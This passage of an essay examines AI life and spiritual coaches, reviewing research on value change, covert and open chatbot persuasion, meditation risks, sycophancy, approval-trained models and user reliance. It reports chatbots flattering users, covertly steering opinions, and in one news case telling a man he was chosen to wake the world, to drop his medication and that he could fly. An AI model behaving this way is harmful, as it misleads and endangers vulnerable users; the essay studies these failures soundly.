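Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off for it afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, builds on work by Paul and Sunstein to object that the nudge may have produced that judgement. Suppose the government nudges a contentedly childless man into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but his gladness doesn't show that the government was entitled to nudge him.

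Asking people both before and after a change can also give the wrong answer. Pettigrew imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he becomes a parent, he will value them at only 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, yet he would be better off without it, because it would leave him valuing his whole life much less. Spiritual practice could affect Mara similarly. She might want detachment now and still prefer it later, but only because nothing matters much to her any more.

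Pettigrew proposes asking at both times and using the weighted averages. With three quarters of the weight on the present self, parenthood scores $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 12 = 99$ and staying childless scores 120, so the nudge fails.

The method works well in that case, but a future self's extreme enthusiasm can decide the result. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a new parent values the life at 128 after valuing it at only 8. If a coach could make Mara equally ecstatic about her new life, the method would favour detachment even if she gave her converted self only 5% of the weight. A cult that reliably produced bliss could pass the same test. Paul raises the related objection that we may not be able to compare the ratings of such different selves. Someone who has learned to accept whatever happens might give every day a 10, and it isn't clear that her 10 means more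 than the old Mara's 8.

### Growth, manipulation and settling for less

None of these calculations includes how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's example can seem sinister or benign depending on the story, even if all the numbers stay the same. In a benign version, he might be learning to love opera. To tell whether a coach is helping Mara grow, we need to know what it did and why.

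A person can grow without knowing where she will end up. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze et al., 2026) argues that in some activities people can settle what they are aiming for only by taking part. A person writing an essay may discover what she wants to say by rejecting drafts. Mara's idea of waking up could develop in the same way, as she tries a practice, notices what it does to her and decides whether she wants more of it. This counts as growth only if she does the noticing and deciding herself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) similarly defines being in control as the ability to set goals as well as achieve them. If the coach sets Mara's goals and then achieves them for her, she has lost control even though she gets everything she now wants.

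Manipulation changes what someone wants by means she would object to if she understood them. A coach manipulates Mara if it sends her messages about the emptiness of success whenever it detects that she is exhausted, because she is then least able to argue. Telling her that Buddhists have criticised ambition for 2,500 years and showing her their arguments would not be manipulation. A company that sells subscriptions could also have a reason to weaken her ties to her job and friends, since she would then have more time for the app.

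The coach can also make Mara easier to satisfy without intending to deceive her. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant soothes her worries about health because it has learned that this satisfies her more than constant encouragement does, and she ends up eating badly and being content with it. Similarly, if Mara's chances of partnership are poor, a coach that maximises her satisfaction might find it easier to stop her wanting partnership than to help her get it.

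This is especially hard to distinguish from spiritual progress, because many traditions recommend wanting less. One test is whether Mara would accept the partnership if the firm offered it tomorrow. If she would eagerly accept, she had only been consoling herself. A calm refusal is harder to interpret, because she may have awakened or the coach may have thoroughly trained her not to want it. To tell which, she would also have to look at what the coach said to her over the past year and whether it ever gave her reasons to keep her old goals.

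Pettigrew is wary of letting governments shape people's ends, even when people endorse the result, and extends this worry to anyone with great power over a person's life. That would seem to include a company whose coach talks to Mara and millions of others every day. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a duty not to interfere when others choose transformative experiences to find out who they will become. Under that duty, a coach could neither push Mara towards a monastery nor talk her out of one.

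### How much AI has shifted people so far

These worries assume that an AI can change what people value. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a short conversation changed people's priorities only until the next task, but a coach can talk with someone for months or years.

The longest test so far concerns politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After participants had four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation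 with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert steering moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects come to about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. But even people who did get a persuasive message shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities shifted no more than the rest. The covert messages were short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Compared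 with users of the ordinary chatbot, users of the covert version rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, but trusted it as much.

This is reassuring about the danger of a company secretly inserting a message into chats about other things, but much less reassuring about spiritual coaching. Mara brings up her values herself and wants to hear about them at length, so her sessions would look more like the open conversation, repeated every day. But an opinion about basic income, which many people have hardly considered, is much easier to change than a lifelong ambition. Velez and colleagues also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so it may have faded.

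Some evidence suggests that such effects can last for weeks. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 0.10 remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but reports no sign that AI could make them more confident. If the same is true of personal values, a coach might more easily loosen Mara's attachment to her career than give her something to replace it.

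Newer models may also be more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. How much a model knows about the user may matter less than people fear. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had personal information about them. A coach that Mara talks to every morning could therefore become important to her even if it remembered very little.

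No study has followed people's deepest values through years of AI coaching. The evidence suggests that large changes are unlikely to come from hidden hints and more likely to come from long, open conversations that the user welcomes.

### When meditation goes badly

A spiritual coach will probably recommend meditation, which most people find pleasant or harmless but some do not. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* (Schlosser et al., 2019) surveyed 1,232 people who meditated regularly, and about a quarter reported a particularly unpleasant experience, such as fear or a distorted sense of self, that they thought meditation had caused. *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample in the United States* (Goldberg et al., 2022) surveyed 434 Americans who had tried meditation. Half reported at least one adverse effect from a list, most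 often anxiety. About one in ten said such effects had made it harder to function, and for about one in a hundred this had lasted a month or more.

These figures rely on people's own judgement of what caused their distress, and anxious people may be more likely to take up meditation. Brief distress also isn't necessarily harmful. Some Buddhist texts describe fear and disgust as normal stages on the way to insight, and many meditators say they are glad to have gone through them.

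If a user says that the world has started to seem unreal and she has hardly slept, an experienced teacher might tell her to stop meditating, eat properly and see a doctor. A coach trained on meditation texts could instead tell her that she has reached an advanced stage and should sit for longer. It might interpret the texts correctly but badly misjudge her condition. If it is also built to reward unbroken streaks of practice, it is more likely to keep her going. The coach should by default treat lost sleep, panic or a lasting sense of unreality as a reason to stop, whatever stage it might represent.

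### Chatbots taken for gurus

Human gurus have always had opportunities to exploit their followers. A chatbot will not seduce users or ask them for property, but it can easily acquire a guru's authority because it can quote scripture, responds patiently and is available at any hour. Products that speak as Jesus or Deepak Chopra also gain authority from someone the user already reveres. Because each user talks to the chatbot alone, users are less able than a guru's students to compare experiences and warn one another.

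In the worst cases, people have come to believe that a chatbot was revealing a hidden reality or their own special role in it. Kashmir Hill's 2025 New York Times article *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* describes a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT whether we live in a simulation. ChatGPT told him that he was one of a few souls placed in a false world to wake it from within. It also advised him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see less of other people. When he asked whether he could fly if he jumped from a 19-storey building, it told him that he could if he believed it completely. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause such breaks with reality.

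Miles Klee (2025) collected similar stories from relatives in Rolling Stone's *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies*. One woman's partner wept over messages in which ChatGPT called him a "spiral starchild", and he told her he might have to leave her because he was growing so fast. A large usage study also found chatbots validating users' grandiose spiritual claims.

Reports like these show that it happens, but not how often, or how many people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people a week, but the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT had made any of them worse. The cases also involve models from 2025, and developers have since worked on how their models respond to delusions.

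Spiritual conversations remain a hard case for such safeguards because ordinary teachings can sound like symptoms of psychosis. A Buddhist may say that the self is an illusion, and an Advaitin that the everyday world is like a dream. A chatbot that treated these statements as symptoms would insult many healthy people. How the person is living is a better guide. If Mara says there is no self and then goes to work, sleeps well and rings her sister, there is little cause for concern. The coach should stop discussing metaphysics and help her reach someone who can see her in person if she says that she alone has been chosen to tell the world so, and hasn't slept for three nights. Most of these traditions expect awakening to make a person less self-important, which offers some support for this approach.

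### The case for an AI spiritual guide

Many people live nowhere near a good spiritual teacher. Some have left a religion that harmed them and don't want another human authority. For them, a chatbot that explains what a Zen teacher and an Advaita teacher would each say about grief, and suggests what to read next, could be very useful. Mara could ask it the naive questions she would be embarrassed to ask a monk. It could also tell her when a human teacher's demands for money or obedience are a warning sign.

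The experimental evidence is indirect. Gál and colleagues (2021) combined 34 randomised trials of mindfulness apps and found small to moderate improvements in stress, anxiety and depression. Most of those apps played recorded instructions, so the trials show that people can benefit from meditation without a teacher present, but provide little evidence about taking spiritual advice from an AI. In *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment*, Jackson and colleagues (2023) studied people who heard sermons from robots or humans, including visitors to a Buddhist temple in Japan. Listeners found the robots less credible, and hearing them weakened their commitment to the religion. Conversation with a current language model is very different from hearing a robot recite a sermon, however, and Klee's interviews suggest that some people now trust chatbots too readily.

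A trial of AI guides would have no test for enlightenment, but researchers could still randomly assign beginners to an AI guide, a human teacher or a book and follow them for a year. They could measure sleep, distress and how often people stopped because of bad effects. They could also ask each participant's family whether the participant had become kinder or easier to live with, since relatives haven't been talking to the guide and may notice changes the participant can't.

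## Approval, reliance and whether the advice helps

Developers mostly learn what users think of an answer just after the users have read it. They seldom wait to find out how a year of coaching has affected someone, though that person's relatives could tell them. A coach trained on immediate reactions will tend to give advice that pleases people straight away, whether or not it helps them later.

### How approval becomes an objective

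A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then adjust it, partly using people's ratings. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, describes the usual method, in which raters choose between possible answers and training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. Developers often train a separate "preference model" to predict these choices, because it can score far more answers than people could read.

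Ordinary users can supply ratings too. Users of the Meta AI chatbot, for example, can give an answer a "Love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict which answers would get this reaction and used its predictions as a reward in further training, alongside separate models for helpfulness and safety.

Approval is a reasonable objective when users can check the answer themselves. If Mara asks for a spreadsheet formula, she soon knows whether it works. *Position* argues that with personal advice, what a user wants to hear often differs from what serves her best in the long term. Suppose Mara asks why she lost a client. The coach could say that the client was unreasonable or that Mara missed two deadlines, and the first answer is more likely to get a thumbs-up.

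Training on results would be better in principle, but Mara's partnership decision is three years away, and the developer will have replaced the model by then. Her result will also depend on much besides the advice. Suppose a better coach raises the chance of promotion from 30% to 33%. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of users needed to detect a difference $d$ between two versions:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{d^2},$$

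where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. Here that means about 3,800 users of each version, followed for three years. If the thumbs-up rate rises from 60% to 70%, about 360 users of each version are enough, and the data might arrive in an afternoon. Even the three-year study would show only which version was better, not which of its thousands of replies made the difference. And some of the users it served worst would have left before anyone recorded their results.

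*RLHS* (2025) simulates the consequences of an answer and trains the model on feedback that takes them into account. This could work well for choices with quick, predictable results, such as buying a product that lacks a feature the user needs. Simulating three years of Mara's career would be much harder.

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the evidence doesn't justify, given because it pleases. It is the opposite of paternalism, because a sycophantic coach neglects Mara's good and tells her what she wants to hear, but one system can have both faults. Mara's coach might praise her 70-hour week because its training rewarded praise, then cancel her dinner because a developer wrote a rule about sleep. The praise may also make her trust the coach more and question the cancellation less.

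### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that flattery affects how people see their own conduct. They first tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

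Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot agreed with them were 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. A developer who relied on those ratings would therefore have chosen the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

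In the other experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor being told that the reply came from an AI changed how right they felt. Participants trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A label reminding Mara that her coach is a machine may therefore do little to protect her.

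These experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so part of the difference may be because disapproval made people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions just after a conversation, not whether anyone apologised to the other person in the conflict.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot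 for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

The difference in satisfaction is small, and the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. Ibrahim and colleagues also found no sign that the sycophantic group had become less humble. But while the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13. If Mara's coach always sees her side of a quarrel, she may start to find her sister difficult by comparison.

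In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging version were more likely to mention objective advice. Nearly half of the participants did not choose the sycophantic chatbot, so developers can't assume everyone wants one.

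### The UK trial

The UK AI Security Institute ran the largest trial of whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice and feel better for it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

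In eight of the conditions, participants discussed their chosen subject. These conditions covered every combination of three settings: whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it was told to give concrete, actionable advice, and whether it could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth condition, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report whether they had followed the advice.

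| Conversation | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Personal advice, all eight conditions | 75.6% |
| Personal advice, with access to personal data | 77.7% |
| Personal advice, without access to personal data | 73.6% |
| Hobbies (control) | 59.5% |

Access to personal data was the only setting that reliably made people more likely to follow advice, and its effect was small. A coach that Mara has used for a year would have far more data than this, so its influence could be greater.

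People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The advice was seldom bad, so following it was usually sensible. An automated checker trained on professionals' judgements flagged only 0.09% of the model's messages as potentially harmful, and the researchers blocked those before participants saw them. The danger is that people might follow bad advice just as readily, which the trial couldn't ethically test.

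Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of life into one well-being score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People whose chatbot had their personal data did slightly better than those whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the hobby group. In every condition, 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed mental health either.

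People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but so did people who followed tips about their hobbies. Acting on almost any suggestion may do people good, or motivated people may be more likely both to act and to improve. A developer who counted how often users followed the coach's advice would learn how much the advice influenced them, but not whether it helped.

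The result is weaker evidence against AI coaches than it may seem. The control group also spent 20 minutes with a friendly chatbot that made suggestions, and no group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either conversation compares with none. A broad well-being score could also miss some benefits. If the chatbot had persuaded Mara to get a mole checked, it might have helped her a great deal without making her happier two weeks later.

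The trial also tested a single session, whereas a coach works on the same goal with someone for months. It used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026. Participants reported their own behaviour, so some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers expected it.

Another trial measured success more objectively. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge. The groups were about equally good at deciding whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

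Part of the problem was that people left out information the chatbot needed to answer correctly. This happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion from the chatbot's answers. The trial used older models, and a coach connected to Mara's medical records would depend less on her description. But the trial still shows why a model's exam results aren't enough to tell whether its users will make better decisions.

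### Longer trials

Users' approval of an AI can also be a poor guide to whether they will approve of it later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions acted warmly and tried to build a relationship, while others were cool and formal.

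People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings from a first conversation, which developers often train on, would therefore have overstated how much people would like the warm versions a month later. People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any point.

The warm versions became less engaging, but users grew sadder about saying goodbye to them, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more strongly while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. The comparison is suggestive, but being sorry to lose a daily habit falls well short of addiction. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

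In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants became more willing to follow the chatbot's advice about relationships as the days passed. Personalisation at first made them less willing, the opposite of its effect in the UK trial. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice from a chatbot that seems to know you may feel presumptuous at first. But one of the two personalised versions had no memories of the user on the first day, so its different instructions may explain part of the effect.

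By the end of the trial, participants in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot relied on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. Akbulut and colleagues think this chatbot may have seemed more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else about taking part may also have affected people's answers.

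*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT daily about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. According to the paper's full title, the support is better only when chosen but "shifts preferences even when it is not". If the same is true of coaching, an employer that required staff to use an AI coach could change whom they turn to without helping them much.

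Studies of purpose-built coaches have also been short, whereas Mara might use hers for decades. Participants in *GROW* (2026) used a coach for goals and well-being for seven days, the last three optional. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an app with an AI well-being coach, on American students for six weeks.

### What happens in real conversations

Trials show what people do when researchers give them a chatbot, while usage data show what they ask for on their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave a person less in charge of her own life:

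- **Reality distortion:** she may come to believe something false. For example, Claude assures Mara that a colleague is plotting against her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** she hands over a judgement about what is right or worthwhile. Mara asks whether she is a bad sister and accepts the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** she hands over an action that ought to express her values. Mara sends her sister an apology that Claude wrote, and it doesn't say what she feels.

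Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations and included the spiritual delusions described earlier. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, which are areas where a life coach works, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

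One group of conversations closely resembles life coaching. Users asked Claude about their spending, drinking or drug use, dating, careers, gaming and self-improvement, and it told them what they "should" and "must" do. It prescribed rigid routines without asking what they thought a meaningful life involved. Users often replied "you're right" or "I'll do it" and adopted Claude's standards as their own. Sharma and colleagues rated this group as moderate, not severe.

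In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by expressing regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but a user who has been misled may still rate the conversation highly.

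Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So training with such a model may not make the problem much worse, but it can't be relied on to remove it.

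### Potential is not proof

The 8% and 5% figures refer to conversations in which disempowerment could happen. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who has power over a patient by controlling her prescriptions and shaping how she understands her illness. She loses nothing if the doctor uses that power as she would wish. Similarly, if Claude tells Mara to stop ordering takeaways and she would have decided the same after thinking about it, she is still acting on her own values. The researchers usually couldn't see what users valued, so they couldn't tell whether those users had been disempowered.

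They found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions users regretted in 0.018%. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot, and someone who has adopted its values may not regret anything.

The higher figures are also imprecise. Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. If a person rated a conversation mild and Claude rated it moderate, they would be within one level of each other, but the conversation would count towards the 8% only under Claude's rating. The data also come from one company's users, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether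 people later followed Claude's advice.

### Does reliance erode autonomy?

The Cosmos Institute's main objection to choice engines is that people who keep accepting good advice may lose the ability to judge it. This objection applies to any coach. It combines three different concerns, which are deference, loss of skill and loss of one's own judgement.

Deference means acting on advice without working out the answer yourself. Mara defers to her dentist about fillings, and this doesn't make her less autonomous, because she has good reason to trust the dentist and could go to another one. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that deference isn't disempowering in itself. It becomes disempowering if it leads Mara to believe false things or act against her own values.

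Losing a skill is often harmless too. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. It would be worse if Mara forgot how to tell her boss she disagreed, because she needs that skill to act on her values.

Losing one's own judgement is the most serious of the three. Mara would have lost hers if she could no longer say what she wanted from her career without asking the coach, or could no longer tell when its advice was bad. This could happen even if she kept all her skills, and she might still write excellent contracts without knowing whether she wanted to be a lawyer.

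The evidence is strongest for deference, since most participants in the UK trial said they had done what GPT-4o suggested. There is some evidence that AI help can weaken skills, such as the study of high-school students who did worse in exams after practising with ChatGPT. The evidence for a loss of judgement is thin. Cheng and colleagues showed that one flattering conversation can distort a judgement, but not that people become worse at judging in general. Akbulut and colleagues found that people with personalised and non-personalised chatbots did not differ in self-efficacy, their confidence in their ability to cope. But that trial lasted five days and had no group without a chatbot, and confidence isn't the same as ability.

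Some heavy users describe something like a loss of judgement. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as severe for dependency, people asked whether to shower or eat first, and one said "my brain cannot hold structure alone". Many of these users were in crisis or had little support from other people. They may have relied on Claude because they were already struggling to decide, and help with the next step may be what someone in that state needs.

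So the argument fails as a general objection to relying on a coach, but reliance does threaten Mara's autonomy when she can no longer evaluate what the coach tells her. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people to use a coach or not for a year, then asking everyone to judge advice that contains deliberate mistakes and to explain an important decision in their own words. If the coached group missed more mistakes or gave vaguer reasons, the worry would have much better support.

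### Present and future selves

Help that looks harmless can still leave a person worse off later. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI should satisfy its user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. They connect this question to the psychological need for competence, which includes being able to change one's behaviour and surroundings. An assistant that does everything for Mara may give her a shallow feeling of competence while her abilities decline.

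Suppose Mara has a series of difficult meetings with her managing partner. If the coach scripts what she says, each meeting scores 8 out of 10. If she prepares alone, the first scores 6, and practice raises the score by half a point each time, up to 9.

| | First meeting | Total over 10 meetings | Total over 20 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The coach writes a script** | 8 | 80 | 160 |
| **Mara prepares alone** | 6 | 79.5 | 169.5 |

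Over ten meetings Mara does slightly better with scripts, but over twenty she does better by practising. A coach that maximises her rating of the next meeting will never learn this. It writes the first script because a rating of 8 is higher than a 6, and since Mara hasn't practised, it faces the same choice before the next meeting. No single script harms her, and she is right to rate each one highly.

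The result depends on Mara eventually becoming better than the script. If her limit were 7, or if the coach kept improving, she would always get better results by using it. She might still prefer to speak for herself, because she wants her boss to know what she thinks or because she wants to be someone who can handle such a conversation. These reasons concern the kind of life she wants, which a score for how well the meeting went doesn't measure.

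Kirk and colleagues mention "friction by design" as a possible response, in which the system deliberately makes its help a little harder to get so that people keep practising. For example, the coach could ask for Mara's own draft before offering a script. But if she hasn't asked for this, the coach is withholding help for her own good, which makes this remedy for sycophancy paternalistic. The coach also can't settle the matter just by asking her what she wants, because she may want the script on the morning of the meeting and wish a year later that she had practised.

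How much friction is reasonable therefore depends on what she wants to be good at, and she can judge that better than the coach can. She could ask it to make her do the work herself when she is preparing to face her boss, but to fill in her tax return without teaching her anything.

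## Roles, rules and duties that keep the user in charge

If Mara wants a finished tax return from her coach but practice for her difficult meetings, she needs a way to tell it which kind of help to give. *Position* proposes an optional mode that developers would train for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Anyone who turned it on could also choose a role for the assistant. The paper's three roles might handle Mara's next meeting with her managing partner like this:

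| Role | What the assistant does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge (does the task) | Writes her a script | She gets no better at speaking for herself |
| Collaborator (thinks with her) | Asks what she wants from the meeting and works on a draft with her | Its ideas crowd out hers |
| Coach (challenges her) | Points out the weakest part of her own draft and asks why she has put the meeting off | It pushes her towards something she doesn't want |

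When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly give a reason based on the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user should be able to overrule it. For example, it might remind Mara that in March she asked to handle these meetings herself. If she replies that today she just needs a script, it writes one. This answers most of the objection to friction by design, because Mara has agreed to the friction, knows the reason for it and makes the final decision.

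Relabelling a model trained to please would achieve little, so *Position* also suggests three kinds of training signal. The least demanding is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's side. A more demanding option is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most demanding is to find out later which conversations users regret and train the assistant to avoid similar ones. The paper's example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. Any one comforting answer may be fine, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation. In the proposed mode, the assistant would point out the repetition and ask whether the user wants a different role.

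Follow-up questions can mislead developers too. Suppose the coach helps 60 of 100 users and leaves 40 worse off. If half of the first group answers but only a tenth of the second does, the company receives 30 good reports and four bad ones, and concludes that the coach helped 88% of its users.

Making the mode optional protects people who don't want to be challenged, but it also misses many who could benefit. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a slim majority chose to continue with the flattering chatbot. *Position* concedes that a free choice of mode doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface framing still steer users. If the app starts as a concierge for everyone, many people will never look for the other roles, and few would pick one called "strict". The paper recommends auditing these design choices. An auditor could randomly assign users different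 default roles and check their settings after a month. If nearly everyone still has the default, the company has in effect chosen for them.

### A coach that asks before it advises

Stanford researchers have built Beebo, an exercise-coaching chatbot in an app called Bloom that tries to draw goals out of its users. In Stanford HAI's *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026), the computer scientist Matthew Jörke criticises commercial apps that collect data, prescribe a workout plan and expect people to follow it. Beebo first asks users what they want, what they have tried and what gets in their way. It then proposes a weekly plan, which they can change by chatting to it.

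An ordinary language model couldn't do this when the researchers simply told it to. It went off topic, gave unrequested advice and made assumptions about the user, so the researchers divided the work into steps. One set of instructions keeps the conversation on a topic until Beebo has covered it. Another picks one of 11 techniques, such as asking an open question or reflecting back what the user has said, and a further step writes a reply that uses it.

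*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested the app for four weeks on 54 Apple Watch owners with low or moderate activity levels. The study randomly assigned 26 to the full app and 28 to a version without AI, which still had weekly plans, reminders and a lock-screen garden that grew as people completed their plans.

| | With Beebo | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reached 150 active minutes a week, before and during the trial | 31% and 74% | 41% and 71% |
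| Planned activity completed | 87% | 83% |
| Change in belief that one's activity is good for one's health (5-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Change in enjoyment of exercise (5-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Change in confidence about exercising regularly | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Participants walked on average 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the trial, but Beebo doesn't seem to have added to the increase. The group without AI increased its steps slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from Beebo. Everyone used some version of the app and earned at least $126, so part of the increase may come from being in a paid study.

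Jörke and colleagues think the change in beliefs may help people stay active for longer, but they didn't test whether it was larger than chance would produce. The change could also be a result of flattery, since Beebo's users became more satisfied with their activity without becoming more active than the other group. The interviews support both interpretations. One participant realised that digging holes in the garden counts as exercise, which is true and useful. Another complained that Beebo accepted whatever they proposed, which a good trainer wouldn't do, and a third felt that it was talking them out of the work by offering to reduce it. A coach that follows its user's lead avoids paternalism, but it may ask too little of someone who wants a push.

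Beebo's users also spent 5.6 times as long in the app. The researchers warn that the friendly manner that kept people interested could lead to attachment or over-reliance. The trial doesn't show whether this approach would work for a decision like Mara's partnership. The participants were already considering or trying to exercise more, so Beebo only had to draw out their reasons and obstacles, whereas Mara's coach would have to ask whether she wants the goal at all.

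### Warnings before a mistake

*Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, describes "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools that would step in at the moment of decision to help people make choices they will later endorse. One is a reflective coach that would let the user do most of the talking and help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. The two would first agree on what kind of support she is looking for. The coach would keep its notes about her encrypted on her own device.

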